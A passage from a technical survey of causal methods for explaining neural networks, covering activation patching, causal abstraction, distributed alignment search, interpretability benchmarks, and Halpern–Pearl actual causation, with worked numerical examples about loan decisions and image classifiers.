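| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Mixed types of variable | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

FADO did worst with normal noise and hidden confounders, where the data often can't determine the causal structure. Its scores elsewhere were high partly because the test SCMs resembled those it was trained on. SHAP's low scores show that it is an unreliable guide to what would change the outcome, not that it failed at its own task of explaining a model's predictions.

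FADO was more accurate than do-Shapley values calculated from the true SCM for three of five families, but less accurate for the two with hidden confounders. FADO could be more accurate with less information because accuracy was measured against each feature's whole effect, whereas do-Shapley values divide effects among features.

The researchers tested FADO on real data from 124 randomised trials. Its estimates for the treatment correlated at 0.85 with the differences the trials measured. CausalPFN, a similar network built to estimate the effect of one specified treatment, reached 0.96. FADO did well for a method that wasn't told which column was the treatment. But in a randomised trial, the association between treatment and outcome already reflects the causal effect, so these results are little evidence that FADO can separate causation from confounding.

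FADO failed a harder test with data from a marketing experiment, in which a retailer sent e-mails to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a column that consisted of the outcome plus some noise. Changing this column couldn't make anybody visit the website, so its true effect was zero, but FADO estimated an effect of 1.03. It also missed the effect of the e-mail, which it estimated as −0.01. SHAP ranked the added column as the most important feature too, but that is reasonable for a method that explains predictions, because the model relied almost entirely on that column. FADO's estimate was wrong, and the same error could easily occur in practice because real datasets often contain columns filled in after the outcome.

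## Intervening on units inside the network

The methods described so far can't distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input. Suppose one network adds three numbers by computing x + y and then adding z, while another computes y + z and then adds x. Any change to the inputs changes both outputs by the same amount, so each input has the same average causal effect, Shapley value and CXPlain score in both networks. These scores show which inputs matter but not how the network combines them. To find out which sum a network computes first, a researcher has to change a value inside it.

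### Indirect effects through neurons and attention heads

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's direct and indirect effects to units inside language models, which predict the next word of a text. They treated a unit as the intermediate variable between cause and outcome, like the aspirin in Pearl's example.

Researchers studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

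They measured the indirect effect through a neuron by keeping "nurse" in the sentence but giving the neuron the value it had when the sentence contained "man". They measured the direct effect by changing the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

Another experiment examined attention heads, which pass information between word positions in a transformer. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect on these continuations passed through each head. In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

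The ten heads could match the whole set because the contributions of the other 134 roughly cancelled out. The researchers chose the ten by repeatedly adding the head that increased the effect most, and many of the remaining heads reduced it.

About 4% of the neurons were also enough to match the effect of all of them. However, the neurons' individual effects in GPT-2 small summed to only 4.0, whereas changing every neuron together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another. Part of the gap probably arises because they measured each effect as the proportional change in a ratio. If each of two neurons triples the ratio, their separate effects are 2 and 2, but together they could multiply it by nine, an effect of 8. Vig and colleagues report, though, that their findings were robust to other measures of bias. For attention heads, the sum of the separate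 effects was always within 11.3% of the joint effect.

### Activation patching

Researchers now usually call this operation activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and measure the change in output. One input is typically a clean prompt that produces the behaviour of interest, and the other is a corrupted version that doesn't. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the usual score for how much of the clean behaviour the copied value restores:

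recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A common test is indirect object identification, in which the network must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right completion is "John". Researchers often measure the logit difference, which here is the network's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before it converts scores to probabilities.

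Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Copying the output of one attention head from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference to 1. This restores (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5, or 60%, of the gap between the two runs.

Asiaee limits the score to the range from 0 to 1, which can make a head that works against the right answer look irrelevant. If copying a different head's output lowered the logit difference to −3, the formula would give −0.2, but the reported score would be 0.

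The direction of copying also matters. Suppose the output is the larger of two units' values, and both units are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Copying either unit's clean value into the corrupted run restores the output, so each unit has a recovery of 1. Copying either unit's corrupted value into the clean run changes nothing. Each unit is therefore sufficient to produce the output, but not necessary. Joshi and colleagues point out that patching supports claims about how a particular edit changes behaviour on the tested prompts, but not the claim that a component is the only mechanism.

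Patching every connection in a large network separately takes many runs, so attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients. It multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted values by the output's gradient with respect to that component. This takes only a few runs for the whole network, but the estimate can be wrong if the gradient changes between the two values. Suppose the output is max(0, h − 1), where h is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run. Patching h raises the output by 1, but the gradient at h = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A more accurate variant, based on Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

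### Causal abstraction

A recovery score measures how much a component matters, but not what its value represents. Asiaee distinguishes claims about the effects of components from claims that a simpler causal model matches the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to test the second kind of claim. They illustrated it with a network that adds three numbers:

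1. Write down a high-level causal model of how the network might work. Here, S = x + y and the output is S + z.
2. Choose a location in the network that might hold S, and a map τ that translates the network's internal states into values of the high-level variables.
3. Run the network on a source input and record the value at that location. Then run it on a base input, with the recorded value inserted at the same location. This is an interchange intervention.
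4. Make the same replacement in the high-level model, and check whether the two outputs agree.

Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). In the high-level model, S becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and the output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the chosen unit holds x + y, the network must also output 12. Other hypotheses about the unit predict different results:

| What the unit holds | Output after the swap |
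|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y + z | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| x + y, but the output doesn't depend on this unit | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

The last row shows the weakness of probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's internal values. A probe would read x + y from that unit, even though the network never uses it.

The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions always have corresponding results:

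τ(network's state under intervention i) = high-level model's state under τ(i)

This must hold for every input and every intervention that τ can translate. Trained networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output.

Some swaps succeed by chance. If x, y and z are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. Even a unit that doesn't affect the output passes the test on the 6.7% of pairs where x + y is the same in both inputs. Chance agreement is much more common when the output is only yes or no, so accuracy means little without a baseline.

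An output of 12 also doesn't prove that the network has already added x and y. A group of units that stores the two numbers separately, before the network adds them, would pass the same test. To rule this out, a researcher has to check whether part of the group holds x alone.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that predicted whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A program had labelled each pair of sentences by comparing corresponding words, then phrases, then the whole sentences. The researchers trained two networks on these labels: BERT, a transformer that Google had trained on ordinary text, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Both were over 99% accurate on their training data, but on new sentences BERT was 88.5% accurate and the LSTM only 46.3%.

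The hypothesis was that BERT did better because it had learned to compare phrases, as the program did. For each type of phrase, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network had labelled correctly and tried all million swaps at each of several locations. They then looked for the largest subset in which every swap gave the result the program predicted. These subsets were much larger for BERT than for the LSTM. Probes found information about how the objects of the two sentences were related at nearly every location in BERT, but the swaps showed that BERT used it at only a few of them.

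This only partly supports the hypothesis. The researchers selected the successful subsets after seeing the results, and a subset needed at least one swap that was supposed to change the label. Most of the swaps in a subset could therefore be ones that were supposed to leave the label unchanged.

### Variables spread across several units

Searching for the right location requires many experiments. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) tried random swaps at only 36 locations in BERT because of limited computing power, then chose the most promising one. The search can also fail because no unit, or separate group of units, holds the variable.

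Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network has to decide whether two inputs are both 1, and it has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs. A natural hypothesis is that h₁ holds x₁ and h₂ holds x₂. We can test this with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing x₁ with its source value in the high-level model changes the output to "yes". In the network, replacing h₁ with its source value gives h₁ = 0.60, while h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the output is still "no" and the hypothesis fails the test.

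But the network does contain x₁, as a combination of the two units. The quantity 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equals x₂, apart from rounding. If we swap the value of the first combination and leave the second unchanged, h₁ and h₂ become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "yes", as predicted. The variables lie along directions 20 degrees away from the axes of the individual units.

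Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. It multiplies the vectors of hidden values from the base and source runs by a rotation matrix, replaces some of the base run's rotated coordinates with those from the source run, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its calculation. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's outputs closer to those that the high-level model predicts. In the original version, the researcher must choose how many coordinates a variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale*, a 2023 paper on the language model Alpaca, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number too.

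The first test of DAS used a network that takes four objects and outputs whether the first two are related in the same way as the last two. The correct output is "yes" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "no" for A, B, C, C. The high-level model first checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. In the network's first layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00, where guessing would give about 0.5. An exhaustive search over groups of neighbouring units reached 0.60, and the closest whole-unit match to the directions DAS learned reached 0.73. The part that held the first comparison contained no usable record of the first object, so the network had stored whether the objects matched, separately from what they were.

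The second test gave a different result. BERT compared sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", where the first implies the second unless the sentence is negative. DAS again reached 1.00 for a model with one variable for negation and another for whether one word implies the other. But the part that held the second variable split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word, so BERT had stored the words separately, like the units that keep x and y without adding them.

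Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It failed on small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. High accuracy is therefore less convincing when DAS searches a very large space. The accuracies of 1.00 also came from the same data that DAS had used to learn the directions.

### Comparing the methods on language models

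For several years, each research group mostly tested its methods on its own tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with four language models. The largest, Llama-3.1, has 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the results may not apply to today's much more capable models.

One part of the benchmark tests circuits, which are sets of components and connections that produce a behaviour. The researchers replace everything outside a circuit with values from a different input, then calculate how much of the full network's logit difference remains, where 1 means all of it. They repeat this for circuits of different sizes, and the method's error is the average distance from 1.

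On indirect object identification, random circuits had an error of about 0.7. Attribution patching with averaged gradients had errors between 0.01 and 0.04 across the four models. Surprisingly, patching each connection exactly was less reliable, with an error of 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues also trained a network with a known circuit, and exact patching identified its connections less accurately than random scores did. They suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection separately, while the test removes many at once.

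The other part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable. For two-digit addition, the variable is whether the units digits produce a carry. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. Only the base has a carry, so replacing its carry value with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

For multiple-choice questions, the variable was the position of the right answer rather than its letter. When the source question has its answer in a different position and uses different letters, swapping the position should make the model output the letter that the base question has at the source's position. A third task used questions about cities, and the variable was the city's continent.

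Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that select individual units or features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to describe hidden values using a few active features out of a very large set. The simplest method swaps the entire hidden vector. The table gives the accuracy in Llama-3.1's best layer, in per cent:

| Variable | DAS | Selected units | Autoencoder features | Entire vector |
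|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple questions | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Answer position, science questions | 84 | 82 | 67 | 72 |
| City's continent | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Carry in addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

DAS had an advantage because only it used the high-level model to construct its features, while the others selected from existing ones. The more informative result is that features from sparse autoencoders, which are designed to find meaningful features, did worse than ordinary units. No method clearly found the carry, and the results for Gemma-2, a smaller model, were no better than chance. The models may add numbers in some other way or store the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate.

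Later in 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues) reported on an open competition using the benchmark. The only team to take part in the search for variables improved the results substantially with nonlinear transformations, which fits the idea that rotations are too restrictive.

To find circuits, one team averaged the scores of four methods. For GPT-2 on indirect object identification, the resulting circuits had 2.43 times the full network's logit difference on average, compared with 1.85 for attribution patching with averaged gradients. The benchmark treats higher values as better on this measure, but a value above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the network does, probably because it leaves out components that work against that answer. Such a circuit does the task well but doesn't describe the network accurately.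 On the error measure, which penalises this, the combined method and attribution patching both scored 0.03.

If two models use the same algorithm, studying the smaller one may be enough. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models do so without identifying the algorithm. They create variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit it uses for the task, which shouldn't change how it does the task. Then they check whether a model's hidden values resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score of 1 means its own variants are no closer than the other model, and 0 means they are always closer.

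They applied the test to GPT-2 and to Pythia, another family of language models, on indirect object identification. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia. They used those studies to choose which components to alter, so the test doesn't yet avoid the work of finding a circuit in the larger model.

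### The effects of concepts

Researchers can train a network to match a causal model instead of searching a finished network for one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) did this with interchange interventions during training. More recent work applies a similar idea to concepts that people use in explanations, such as "has a crest" for a bird. A classifier may report "red plumage" for every cardinal while its prediction depends on the crest.

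Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, address this with CCW-Net. It takes the last hidden layer of an existing network and converts it into one vector for each concept. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction describes how it appears. A new output layer then calculates the answer from these vectors alone. Training has three causal objectives:

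- Replacing an absent concept's vector with one for a present concept shouldn't change the output.
- The separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the right output.
- The contributions of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect.

In one experiment, a simulated aircraft followed another, and the concepts were lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. Two were always present. The researchers compared similar situations that differed in one concept, such as climbing instead of diving, and swapped the concept vectors between them. They measured how far each of the other concepts' vectors moved the output, then calculated the share that came from concepts that were present. They used the same measure for a racing game. For photographs of birds, they set each concept to absent in turn and used no causal objectives. The table gives the share for concepts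 that were present, in per cent:

| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without causal objectives | Earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
| Racing game | 89.8 | 87.5 | 33.1 |
| Birds | not tested | 91.3 | 41.6 |

The earlier models recognised the concepts almost as accurately as CCW-Net did. For the aircraft, the earlier model was over 90% accurate, but its share was only 50%, as one would expect if all four concepts had equal influence. Recognising concepts accurately therefore doesn't guarantee a correct explanation of the output. When the researchers made 10% of the aircraft labels wrong in a separate set of tests, CCW-Net's share also fell, from 97.3% to 71.6%, while the accuracy of its concepts hardly changed.

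Most of the improvement came from CCW-Net's structure, not its causal objectives. In the racing game, its average squared error in reproducing the expert's actions was about 28 times that of the earlier model, though Rountree and colleagues observed that both could complete the track. CCW-Net replaces the original output layer, so its explanations describe the new network and don't show how the original one used the concepts.

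The first objective is also questionable, because a concept's absence may be good evidence for a class. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises Irish setters partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout. Adding the snout should then lower the score for "Irish setter", and CCW-Net's first objective would penalise that drop.

Hesse and colleagues say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 × (setter's coat) − 3 × (spaniel's snout) + 3, where each feature is 0 or 1. A photograph of a setter gives an activation of 5, and adding a spaniel's snout lowers it to 2. Attribution methods usually explain the score for "Irish setter" using a photograph of a setter, which contains no spaniel's snout. Hesse and colleagues therefore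 also calculate attributions for "Irish setter" on photographs of other dogs, where the snout can receive a negative attribution. Attributions can be noisy, so a negative value alone doesn't prove that the network relies on the snout's absence.

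## Finding the actual causes of a single output

An average causal effect describes what usually happens when a feature changes, and Shapley values divide an output among the features. Someone whose loan application was refused may instead want to know which facts caused that particular refusal. Philosophers call these facts its actual causes. Lawyers often look for them with the but-for test, which says that one event caused another if the second wouldn't have happened but for the first.

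The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the output. Let f = max(x₁, x₂), where each input is 0 or 1, and suppose both are 1. Replacing either input with 0 leaves the output at 1, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Methods that mask one feature at a time, such as CXPlain, have the same problem. Masking either one leaves the loss unchanged, so CXPlain's importance shares are 0/0, which is undefined.

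Shapley values also account for masking both inputs. If masked inputs are set to 0, whichever input is restored first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. But each also gets 1/2 for min(x₁, x₂), which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. So Shapley values don't show whether either input alone was enough or both were necessary.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

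The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual causes in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again. In every version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions, where X can be one variable or several:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
2. With some set of other variables W held fixed (possibly none), changing X would have prevented the outcome.
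3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ in the second condition. In the original, the variables in W can take values other than their actual ones, but the outcome must still happen when X = x, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. The 2005 version also requires the outcome to happen when only some of the variables in W take their new values. In the 2015 version, W can have only its actual values, which makes these extra requirements unnecessary.

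For max at (1, 1), the first two versions let us hold x₂ at 0. The output then depends on x₁, so x₁ = 1 is a cause, and so is x₂ = 1 by the same argument. In the 2015 version, we can hold x₂ only at 1, so changing x₁ has no effect. The cause is the pair, and each input is only part of it. For min, each input is a cause by itself in all three versions. Halpern considers it arguably an advantage that the 2015 version treats the two functions differently.

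The 2005 revision dealt with cases like this. Two gunmen, B and C, could each kill a prisoner, but B's gun works only if A loads it. A loads it, B never fires, and C shoots the prisoner dead. The original version counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C hadn't. The later versions do not count it as a cause.

### Degree of responsibility

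Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced a graded measure of causation, the degree of responsibility, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. For max at (1, 1), one other input has to change, so each input has a responsibility of 1/2. For min at the same point, no other input has to change, so each has a responsibility of 1.

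If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning voter's responsibility is 1. The eleven responsibilities in the first election sum to 11/6, so they aren't shares. With a vote for the opponent as the substitute, each winning voter's Shapley value would be 1/11 in the first election and 1/6 in the second.

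Chockler and Halpern's measure agrees fairly well with human judgement. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked people to assign responsibility to members of a group that had played a counting game. The measure predicted their answers better than a simple counterfactual model did.

### Minimal sets of pixels

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to photographs in a tool called ReX. Their SCM has one variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the classifier's original output when all the others are masked.

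They proved that this matches the 2015 definition if we start from a fully masked image that the classifier labels differently. The masking of those pixels is then an actual cause of the lost answer. The question is therefore which pixels would restore the answer, not which pixels' removal would change it. A pixel's sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. For max, either input is enough alone, so each gets 1. For min, the only explanation contains both, so each gets 1/2. This reverses the order of the two functions:

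| Measure for each input at (1, 1) | max(x₁, x₂) | min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when masked alone | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sufficient responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |

Checking whether a set of pixels is an explanation is co-NP-complete, which means that no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. ReX therefore approximates:

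1. It divides the image into four random rectangles and runs the classifier with each combination of them visible.
2. It assigns responsibility to the rectangles. If two are enough only together, each gets 1/2.
3. It divides the rectangles that matter again, until they contain fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
4. It repeats this from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results to rank the pixels.
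5. It reveals pixels in order of rank until the classifier gives its original answer.

The final set of pixels is always sufficient but may include unnecessary ones. For ResNet50, a standard image network, ReX's explanations covered 3.3% of each ImageNet photograph on average, compared with 4.9% for GradCAM, 6.5% for LIME and 67% for KernelSHAP. For a vision transformer, ReX's explanations covered 17% and LIME's covered 22%. ReX took about six seconds per image.

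Measuring size favours ReX, the only method in the comparison designed to find small sufficient sets, although Chockler and colleagues applied ReX's last step to every method's ranking. They also measured how quickly the classifier's confidence rose as they revealed pixels in order of rank. By this measure, ReX did best on all four datasets with ResNet50, but LIME beat it on all four with the vision transformer.

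Photographs often resemble the max example, in that several separate regions are each enough for the classifier to recognise the object. One picture of a starfish had four. Masking the most important region of such a picture changes the output little, because the other regions are still visible. A test like Schwab and Karlen's, which masks the top-ranked pixels and measures the fall in confidence, can therefore give an accurate ranking a low score. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) extends the approach to find several explanations of one image.

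An answer such as "no tumour" is harder to explain, because a tumour could be anywhere and no pixel matters more than the rest. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, suggest choosing a net of pixels that can't be part of a tumour, spaced more closely than the width of the smallest tumour. They also suspect that some pixels might affect others, and call for research on this. Chockler and colleagues reply, much as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did, that changing some pixels doesn't change the others.

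### Sufficient and counterfactual explanations

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) considers features that affect one another. In its example, a bank grants a loan if income + 5 × savings is more than 225,000, and savings equal 0.3 × income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and gets the loan. The bank might say that the income and deposit were enough. But if the applicant had relied on this explanation and spent 20,000 of the savings before the decision, the bank would have refused the loan.

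Beckers's sufficient explanation therefore consists of values that guarantee the output and a list of variables that nobody may interfere with, here the savings. Savings of 45,001 would guarantee the loan whatever the applicant's income and deposit, so an explanation citing those savings needs no such list.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have produced a different output. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. The applicant would need an income just over 100,000 if savings stayed the same, but just over 85,000 if savings rose with income. Beckers's explanations also specify which variables must keep their actual values and which must continue to follow their equations, so the applicant knows when the advice applies.

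Actual causes come between these two kinds of explanation. In Beckers's definition, a value is an actual cause compared with some alternative if it belongs to a minimal sufficient explanation and the alternative wouldn't have served at least as well. Consider an applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 50,000. The bank would grant the loan whatever the income, so there is no counterfactual explanation in terms of income. But an income of 250,000 is sufficient even without the savings, and 200,000 isn't, so the income is an actual cause compared with 200,000. This matters to an applicant who is considering both taking a job that pays 200,000 and spending the savings. By the same reasoning, each input in the max example is a cause by itself, as in the original Halpern–Pearl definition.

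Comparing a condition with its alternatives rules out some sufficient conditions that aren't causes. If a fire sets off sprinklers that put it out, the fire is sufficient for the building to survive, as long as nobody interferes with the sprinklers. The absence of a fire would have been sufficient even if someone had interfered with them, so the fire isn't an actual cause of the building's survival.

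Beckers also applies the definition to fairness. Suppose one recruiter rejects all religious applicants, another rejects all non-religious applicants, and either can veto an application. Changing an applicant's religion never changes the result, so religion fails a but-for test for discrimination. Under Beckers's definition, religion is still an actual cause of every rejection.

He proved that the different notions of sufficiency coincide when no input affects another, and that the same is true of the different notions of counterfactual dependence. The distinctions therefore matter when considering changes to applicants' lives, where one input can affect another, but not when considering only changes to the entries on a form.

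### Searching for every cause

When inputs affect one another, each variable can be changed, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation, so an exact search over n variables has to consider up to 3ⁿ combinations. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, August 2026) presents an algorithm that considers many combinations together. For each group of combinations, it calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output. It discards the group if the outcome can't change and splits it if the bounds are inconclusive.

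In their example, an applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, but no unsecured debt. A network estimates the risk of default at 0.66, above the bank's limit of 0.5. Reducing the expenses would lower the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Negative cash flow is also a cause, but only if unsecured debt stays at its actual value. If unsecured debt could change, ending the negative cash flow in this applicant's SCM would lead to unsecured debt and keep the risk high.

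The new algorithm found all minimal causes within 180 seconds for every test SCM with up to 28 variables. Trying every combination worked reliably only up to 20 variables. At that size, it took a median of 92 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for the new algorithm. More than two thirds of the completed runs had several minimal causes.

Strobel and colleagues also examined a network that selects households in a US food-assistance programme for review. Across 11 cases, the median number of causes was 23. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the causes were spurious according to their SCM. Even a correct list of 23 causes would be hard for a caseworker to use. The method also requires an SCM of the inputs and accepts only yes-or-no variables.

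### Averaging instead of searching

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, September 2026) gives up the exact search. Its example is a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects everybody else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. Better credit wouldn't have helped her, and neither would being a man, because she would then have failed the credit check. Yet the bank never looked at her credit, so her gender seems to be the cause. The 2015 definition gives this answer if the SCM has a variable for failing the check. Alice didn't fail it, and if we hold that fact fixed, she would have received the loan as a man.

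The definition requires only one set of fixed variables that reveals such a dependence. The new method, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), draws many sets at random, along with alternative values for the possible cause. For each draw, it checks whether the outcome persists with the actual value and changes with the alternative. It then averages the results into a graded score. The method works for continuous variables and chance events.

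In a second version of the example, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and sometimes makes exceptions. Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that an outcome would happen with the actual value but not with the alternative. For Alice, this probability is 0.18 for credit and 0.045 for gender. PCI ranks gender first, but if it holds no variables fixed, it ranks credit first, as Pearl's measure does.

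With a 60-minute limit, simple enumeration of causes failed at 17 variables, while PCI worked up to between about 73 and 145 variables. At 89 variables, PCI identified causes correctly 85% of the time. The comparison exaggerates PCI's advantage over exact methods in general, since Strobel and colleagues' algorithm reached 28 variables in three minutes on its own test problems.

PCI also requires a full probabilistic causal model, and its scores depend on the distributions the analyst chooses to sample from. If very few sets reveal a dependence, random sampling may miss them, and finding them can take as much computation as an exact search. Urbaniak and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a score is positive exactly when the 2015 definition identifies an actual cause.

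### Disputed verdicts and the choice of variables

Faster algorithms don't fix a definition that gives the wrong answer. In a well-known example, an assassin decides not to poison somebody's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the person survives. Most people wouldn't call the antidote a cause of survival, but it is one under the original and 2005 versions of the definition, and part of one under the 2015 version. The person survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and both are true, so the equation is the same as in the max example. It is also the same when lightning and a dropped match both occur and each is enough to start a forest fire, but people readily call both of those causes. No definition that uses only the equations can agree with people's intuitions in both cases.

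In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) responded by adding information about what is normal. An analyst can then ignore imagined situations that are less normal than what happened, such as one with poison in the coffee. This resolves the example, but the analyst now has to decide what counts as normal. Halpern acknowledges that he can't prove any definition of causation is right, and he judges definitions by their usefulness.

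Verdicts also depend on which variables the SCM includes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. An SCM with only the two throws and the broken bottle is again the max example, so it treats the throws alike. Adding a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle distinguishes them. Billy's rock didn't hit, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. Halpern answers the charge that the choice of variables is arbitrary by saying they should reflect what the person asking cares about, such as how the bottle broke.

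Using a network's own intermediate variables to find causes can produce strange results. One network could calculate max(x₁, x₂) as x₁ + h, where the hidden unit h is max(0, x₂ − x₁). At (1, 1), h is 0. If we hold it there and change x₁ to 0, the output falls to 0, so x₁ = 1 is a cause in the 2015 version. Changing x₂ to 0 instead has no effect, whatever we hold fixed. Another network could calculate the same function as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), which makes x₂ the cause instead. This difference might be informative to an engineer, but a loan applicant with two equally good qualifications would be unlikely to accept an explanation that credits only one of them because of the order of a subtraction.

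## What should replace a removed value

A network needs a value for every input, so an analyst who removes a value has to replace it with another. CXPlain uses a fixed value such as zero, marginal Shapley values use random draws, and activation patching copies a value from another run. The choice of replacement can determine which feature looks most important.

### One applicant, five substitutes

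Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for every $1,000 of income, plus 30 points if they have savings of at least $10,000. Out of every ten applicants, four have an income of $50,000 and savings of $50,000. One has an income of $30,000 and the same savings, and five have an income of $30,000 and no savings. An applicant with $50,000 of each scores 80. The table shows how far this score falls, on average, when we replace one of the two values:

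| Substitute | Income replaced | Savings replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50 | 30 |
| Mean of all applicants | 12 | 0 |
| Random draw from all applicants (marginal) | 12 | 15 |
| Random draw from applicants who match on the other feature (conditional) | 4 | 0 |
| Likeliest value given the other feature | 0 | 0 |

Savings matter more than income if we replace the removed value with a marginal draw, but less if we replace it with zero, the mean or a conditional draw. Replacing income with zero compares the applicant with somebody who earns nothing, and nobody in this population does. Savings have no importance with the mean because average savings are $25,000, which still earns the 30 points. They also have no importance with the conditional draw, because everybody who earns $50,000 has savings.

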